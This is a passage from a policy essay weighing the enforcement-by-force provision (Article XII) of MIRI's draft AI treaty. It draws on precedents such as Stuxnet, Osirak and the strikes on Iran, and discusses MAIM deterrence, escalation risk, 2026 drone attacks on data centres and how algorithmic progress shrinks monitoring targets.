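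The United States and Israel reportedly also created Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant by altering their speed. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. Iran replaced them and its output of enriched uranium continued to grow, so the delay to its enrichment program was probably modest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also uses Stuxnet as a model for covert sabotage of AI projects.

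Neither government has officially admitted responsibility for Stuxnet or offered a legal justification. According to Martynova's *Article 51 and cyberspace*, the UN Charter's rules on force and self-defence are ambiguous for cyber operations, which may have made secrecy more attractive. Stuxnet matches Article XII's provision for cyber sabotage but not its requirement for a public statement.

In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined nine days later. Both claimed self-defence, and the Security Council authorised neither attack. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, as The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reported in November 2026. Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into the bombed facilities since the strikes,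 and has not accounted for its highly enriched uranium.

International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) puts the uranium stockpile at 441 kilograms. That may be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The strikes badly damaged the plants but left other governments knowing less about the uranium. An attack on a data centre could have a similar result if the developer had already copied its model elsewhere.

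Iran blames the attacks for the loss of inspections. According to The Jerusalem Post, it argues that the United States would learn what the inspectors found and might use it for further strikes. Iran has an interest in making this argument, but MIRI's draft would give inspected states the same worry, because the Coalition Technical Body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, the two countries best able to carry out an attack.

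After MIRI published the November draft, a larger war began with American and Israeli strikes in late February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). In June the United States launched new strikes, and Iran retaliated against Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026). The United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal that month, but by early July *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles* (Turse, 2026) was describing its collapse.

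By mid-November, the war had lasted nine months, talks were deadlocked, and neither the United States nor Israel had carried out major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. Earlier that month, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported that President Trump considered renewed attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress.

Of the precedents cited, the June 2025 campaign most closely resembles the protective actions in Article XII. Two states decided for themselves that a weapons programme had become too dangerous, and they attacked its equipment. The 2026 war is a poor model because most of the bombing has been aimed at targets outside the weapons programme, while Article XII would confine protective actions to the prohibited project.

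### Iraq and the Osirak reactor

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA handled the nuclear one. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent. Inspections backed by force can disarm a country, but Iraq had just lost a war and the inspectors had the Council's authority.

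Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed it for four days in Operation Desert Fox. They argued that earlier Security Council resolutions authorised the strikes, but Russia and China rejected that interpretation. American commanders estimated that the bombing set Iraq's missile programme back by a year or two. The inspectors had left just before the bombing began, and inspections did not resume until 2002.

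After the 2003 invasion, an American-led search team concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors had looked like evidence of hidden weapons, but that inference was largely wrong. Under Article XII, other states might draw the same inference from a government that refused to admit inspectors to a data centre.

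MIRI's draft treaty leaves out Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, a reactor under construction near Baghdad. Israel said it had acted in self-defence because Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Iraq was a member of the NPT and had accepted IAEA inspection. In Resolution 487 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to compensation.

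Osirak is the most direct legal test of the argument in Article XII, and the argument was rejected. Reactions to the Israeli strikes of 2025 were more divided. Many Western governments emphasised Iran's violations of its nuclear obligations, while most developing countries accused Israel of breaking international law. Governments that criticised Iran did not necessarily accept Israel's legal argument, though a supporter of Article XII could take their reaction as a sign that states are becoming more tolerant of preventive force.

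Historians disagree about whether the Osirak strike worked. Its defenders point out that Iraq lost a possible source of plutonium and still had no bomb in 1991. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the attack. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein began a secret and much larger effort to enrich uranium, which brought Iraq close to a weapons capability by the Gulf War. Her account makes it more likely that the strike hastened the programme, though nobody can know what Iraq would have done with a working reactor.

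### Targets as powerful as the United States or China

Scher and colleagues claim only that precedent shows a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". Most of their examples meet that standard, because states did impose sanctions, sabotage equipment, force a country to accept inspectors and bomb nuclear plants. But Article XII would also authorise any member to attack a non-member and have the other members promise not to retaliate, and none of the examples involved a treaty with either provision.

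None of the targets was nearly as powerful as the United States or China. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and when North Korea tested one, the Security Council responded only with sanctions, in Resolution 1718. The examples are therefore more relevant to a small or medium-sized state that starts a prohibited project than to the United States or China, where most frontier AI development takes place.

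Superpowers have twice considered attacking China's nuclear programme. American officials discussed it in 1963 and 1964, before China's first nuclear test, and raised the possibility of Soviet cooperation. In 1969, during a border conflict with China, a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. Neither government went ahead, even though China was far weaker than it is today.

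## Whether the threat of force would prevent a project or start a war

Article XII would work best if no state ever had to use it. A government that expected others to destroy a prohibited AI project might decide not to start one. This deterrence depends on the government believing that other states would notice the project and attack it.

### An explicit threat

Arms-control treaties often leave the possibility of force unstated, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could do the same. They favor stating it because a state that knows how others will respond to a violation is less likely to commit one, and because a written provision can set limits on force. Without one, states might still attack a dangerous project, but they would have no agreed rules for doing so.

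The first reason is weaker because Article XII permits states to act but does not oblige them to, so a violator could still hope that nobody would take the risk. The second reason holds even if states might not carry out the threat, since governments could cite the written limits against a state that went too far.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), a post from the same month as the November draft, takes a different view of deterrence. MIRI expects that some powerful actors will want superintelligence so much that they "cannot be deterred", so other states must make it impossible for them to build it. A footnote adds that it may be enough for the worried states to fear that such actors exist. The post compares the agreement to wartime alliances that rivals formed to defeat a threat rather than deter it, such as the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, or China's Nationalists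 and Communists against Japan.

The two positions are compatible if the threatened attack would succeed. Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation for an act, from deterrence by denial, which threatens to make the act fail. Article XII mostly relies on denial. A government that was sure to lose its chips before it finished the project would have little reason to start, and if it started anyway, the attack would stop it. But if the project was hidden or well protected, or its owner had nuclear weapons, other states might be unable to stop an actor they had failed to deter.

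The wartime comparison is also limited because those alliances fought an outside enemy, whereas this coalition would include the two countries best able to build ASI. MIRI concedes that the threat is not external in the usual sense, but suggests that people could think of a dangerous AI as a hostile foreign power. However, the coalition would have to act before that AI existed, so its target would be a human project, perhaps one run by a member. MIRI also notes that coalitions last only as long as the threat. This one might have to last for decades, and if it worked, the danger would remain hypothetical throughout.

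### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing, so neither could expect to win a race. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM a state would strike first to stop the project, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

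Under MAIM, rivals can go on developing AI without a treaty, and each decides for itself when the other has gone too far. MIRI's draft would instead have states agree on numerical limits, monitor each other's chips and promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. MAIM could still lead to such an agreement. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, and they expect the threat of sabotage to push governments towards accepting both.

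Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has estimated how likely MAIM is to work if the United States leads and China responds. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the theory into three claims:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI (70 per cent).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (60 per cent).
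- The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these figures gives about 25 per cent. The figures are personal judgments, and the claims affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. An agreement like MIRI's would probably make the first claim more likely to hold, because its members would already have declared ASI a threat to everyone. It would have less effect on the other two, since a state would still have to attack and the target would still have to give way.

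Critics of MAIM doubt that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough to know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals include measures to improve it. The draft's inspections address this criticism better for declared data centres, but they do little about hidden ones or those in non-Party states.

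Another criticism is that MAIM has no clear red line. A country could expand its AI projects in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the line, and argue that an ambiguous threat can also deter. The treaty's Strict Threshold is precise, but it is set below the level expected to be dangerous, so a violator might doubt that anyone would bomb a data centre over a training run slightly above it.

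David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, also criticized MAIM. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he argued that automated research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond, and that sabotage would harm a determined rival too little to deter it. They answer that most projections allow months or years, and that a rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down.

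The objection that a state may have little to lose by pursuing a prohibited project also applies to Article XII, because the state loses the project whether it gives it up or others destroy it. The draft does give states some reason to comply, since those that do can keep using their chips for permitted work. But that might not matter much to a government that expected superintelligence to give it control of the world.

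### War between nuclear powers

An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could cause the kind of catastrophe that the agreement is meant to prevent. Nuclear-armed rivals have never fought a major direct war, as Delaney notes, so there is little evidence about how they would respond. AI data centres support a country's economy and armed forces, and its government might mistake a limited strike for the start of a larger attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better protection of data centres could increase this danger, because deterrence would depend on missiles alone if cyberattacks and other sabotage no longer worked.

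The usual reply is that states can escalate gradually. Delaney lists possible attacks ranging from cyberattacks and covert sabotage, through the assassination of researchers and conventional missile strikes, to nuclear attacks. A state could begin with the mildest measures and negotiate before it tried anything worse. Delaney also suggests that supporters of MAIM build data centres in remote places and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could stop a project without bombs. However, weaker security would also make a dangerous model easier to steal.

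Whether an attack is worth the risk depends on how dangerous the project is. Suppose an attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping a project and a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. If nuclear war and an AI catastrophe were equally bad, the attack would reduce the expected harm only if the project had more than a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. If the AI catastrophe were five times as bad, the figure would fall to 4 per cent. MIRI would put the risk from a serious attempt at superintelligence well above both figures. The risk from a single training run just over the Strict Threshold would probably be far below both, so bombing it just to enforce the limit would do more harm than good.

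American analysts are already discussing such attacks without any treaty. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks, would affect competition between the United States and China. Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, urged the US government to plan for extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres. At an online event in early September, he said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify a strike.

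Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes the report as a call for the United States to start preparing drills. But Stokes also called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, as the French site Developpez.com notes in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Unlike Article XII, the plan aims to stop China from reaching AGI first but would not require the United States to stop.

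Chinese reactions suggest how a target might see such a strike. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), reported criticism that the proposal was "extremely reckless" and used a hypothetical technology to justify attacks on civilian infrastructure. A treaty that bound China and the United States equally would address part of this criticism, but only if China trusted the United States to obey it.

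### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Countries at war have already attacked data centres. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Six months later Amazon's Bahrain region was still offline, and the company could not recover data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

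In July Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's data centre in Bahrain, in response to alleged American strikes on an unfinished nuclear plant. Morales (2026) reported in *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* that Amazon had moved its operations elsewhere in early April. In October Ukrainian drones knocked out several data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex, according to Collins (2026) in *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes*.

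Drones can evidently put a large commercial data centre out of action for months. The Iranian and Ukrainian attacks are weaker evidence about escalation. Russia did not respond to Ukraine's attacks with nuclear weapons, but the two countries had already been at war for years. A surprise peacetime attack by the United States or China on the other would be a much greater shock. There is also no sign that Iran or Ukraine was trying to stop an AI training run.

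Owners may respond by making their sites harder to hit. The Emirates is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and Khoja argued in 2025 that the largest AI data centres were too big and produced too much heat to bury easily, but the attacks on data centres give builders a stronger reason to try.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes to deter conflict over AI by making the systems that support AI more resilient. This could make a limited attack less tempting, but it would also make Article XII harder to enforce, since a state would need more powerful weapons to stop a protected project.

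### False or weak intelligence

A government could attack because its intelligence was wrong, or use a weak claim as a pretext. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model that spring to produce an intelligence report. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

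Mistakes about AI projects could be easier to make, because satellites can show a data centre's size and cooling equipment but not whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues propose putting inspectors inside the facilities, which would let an innocent Party prove its innocence. They also include the ban on pretexts, the public statement and the later review, though the United States or China could veto an adverse finding.

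Countries may struggle to agree on inspections. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. They could not agree on a complete ban, so the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. AI inspections involve a similar conflict, because the access needed to reduce doubt can also reveal military or commercial secrets. Better AI tools for analysing the data would improve detection but also expose more secrets. Daley adds that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have no incentive to accept monitoring.

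Negotiators could reduce the danger of a false claim by requiring a state to show its evidence to independent experts before any military strike. This would delay the strike and might expose intelligence sources, but the state could still begin with sanctions or reversible sabotage.

### States that refuse to take part

Countries outside the agreement would probably object to a coalition using force against them under rules they had not accepted, with the United States and China deciding how to interpret those rules. Even a government with no interest in superintelligence might see this as a threat to its sovereignty.

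MIRI hopes to avoid most of these conflicts by persuading countries to join. It proposes offering members access to supervised computing, giving poorer members technical help, and having rich members pay a larger share of the monitoring costs. Members could also ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. MIRI notes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. This pressure might be enough to make countries join, but reluctant members might be less willing to share intelligence or report violations.

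The United States and China would take much less risk by keeping AGI from countries further behind than by fighting each other, as a reader argues in a comment on MIRI's coalition post. But of all the uses of Article XII, this one would look most like two great powers protecting their own position.

### Renewed racing and the evidence from wargames

The threat of force could also fail if members doubted that it would work. MIRI acknowledges that a state with its own chips might abandon the agreement and join the race if it was not certain that others could stop a rival's project. Doubt about a single project could then lead several countries to resume development. To keep members confident, MIRI proposes limiting the chips available outside the coalition and detecting projects early. This is less reassuring if the violator is a member with large data centres.

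A critic in an online discussion of the draft reported that "a number of wargames" had simulated this sort of regime and that it often broke down. The critic preferred to let AI development continue under strict controls, partly because a long halt gives governments more time to withdraw. The comment is weak evidence about Article XII because it does not describe the players, the rules or how the regime failed. It also does not show whether the threat of force caused the breakdowns or came too late to prevent them.

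The concern about time is reasonable even without the wargames. An agreement with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have about a 10 per cent chance of collapsing within five years and a 45 per cent chance within thirty. The critic also supported making withdrawal harder, which would reduce the yearly risk.

### Controls that do not require an attack

Scher and colleagues suggest mutual shutdown switches as a barrier to withdrawal. These would be faster than a missile and endanger fewer people, but each government would have to trust that the other could not use them in an unrelated crisis and that hackers could not activate them.

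If chips needed licences from several states, a country would find it harder to keep them running by blocking a signal, because they would stop if no approval arrived. But licensing would not cover existing chips, and a country might find a way to remove the lock.

Scher and colleagues also suggest placing important AI data centres in third countries, whose governments could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement. The owner would then have no hardware at home for a sudden attempt to build superintelligence. The host would need to be strong enough to resist pressure from the owner. The attacks on Amazon's Gulf sites also show that placing a data centre abroad does not keep it out of a war.

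These measures would all be less provocative than an airstrike. They also make the threat more believable, since a government would probably be more willing to withhold a licence than to bomb a nuclear power. But they work only on chips that the coalition has found and modified.

### Better algorithms and smaller targets

Hidden chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Under the draft's assumption, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a capability that initially requires 10^26 FLOP would require only 10^24 after about 4.2 years. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated a yearly fall by a factor of about six, which would shorten the time to about 2.6 years.

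The table shows how soon a smaller cluster could match a run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s in the same time:

| H100 chips needed | Years at threefold progress | Years at sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

On these figures, a project could run on fewer than 100 chips in about three to four years, which would make it very hard for intelligence services to find. In less than six years it would fit on 16 chips, which the draft allows outside monitored facilities. Progress in chip design would shorten these times.

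The draft bans research into better algorithms and chips to prevent this. If the ban slowed algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the computing power needed would take more than eleven years to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. MIRI also expects that a country with few chips would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage in computing power.

Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable because few people do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview them, monitor their employment and protect whistleblowers. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. A military strike on such a project would have almost nothing to hit, so governments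 would have to rely on police, intelligence services and informants to stop it.
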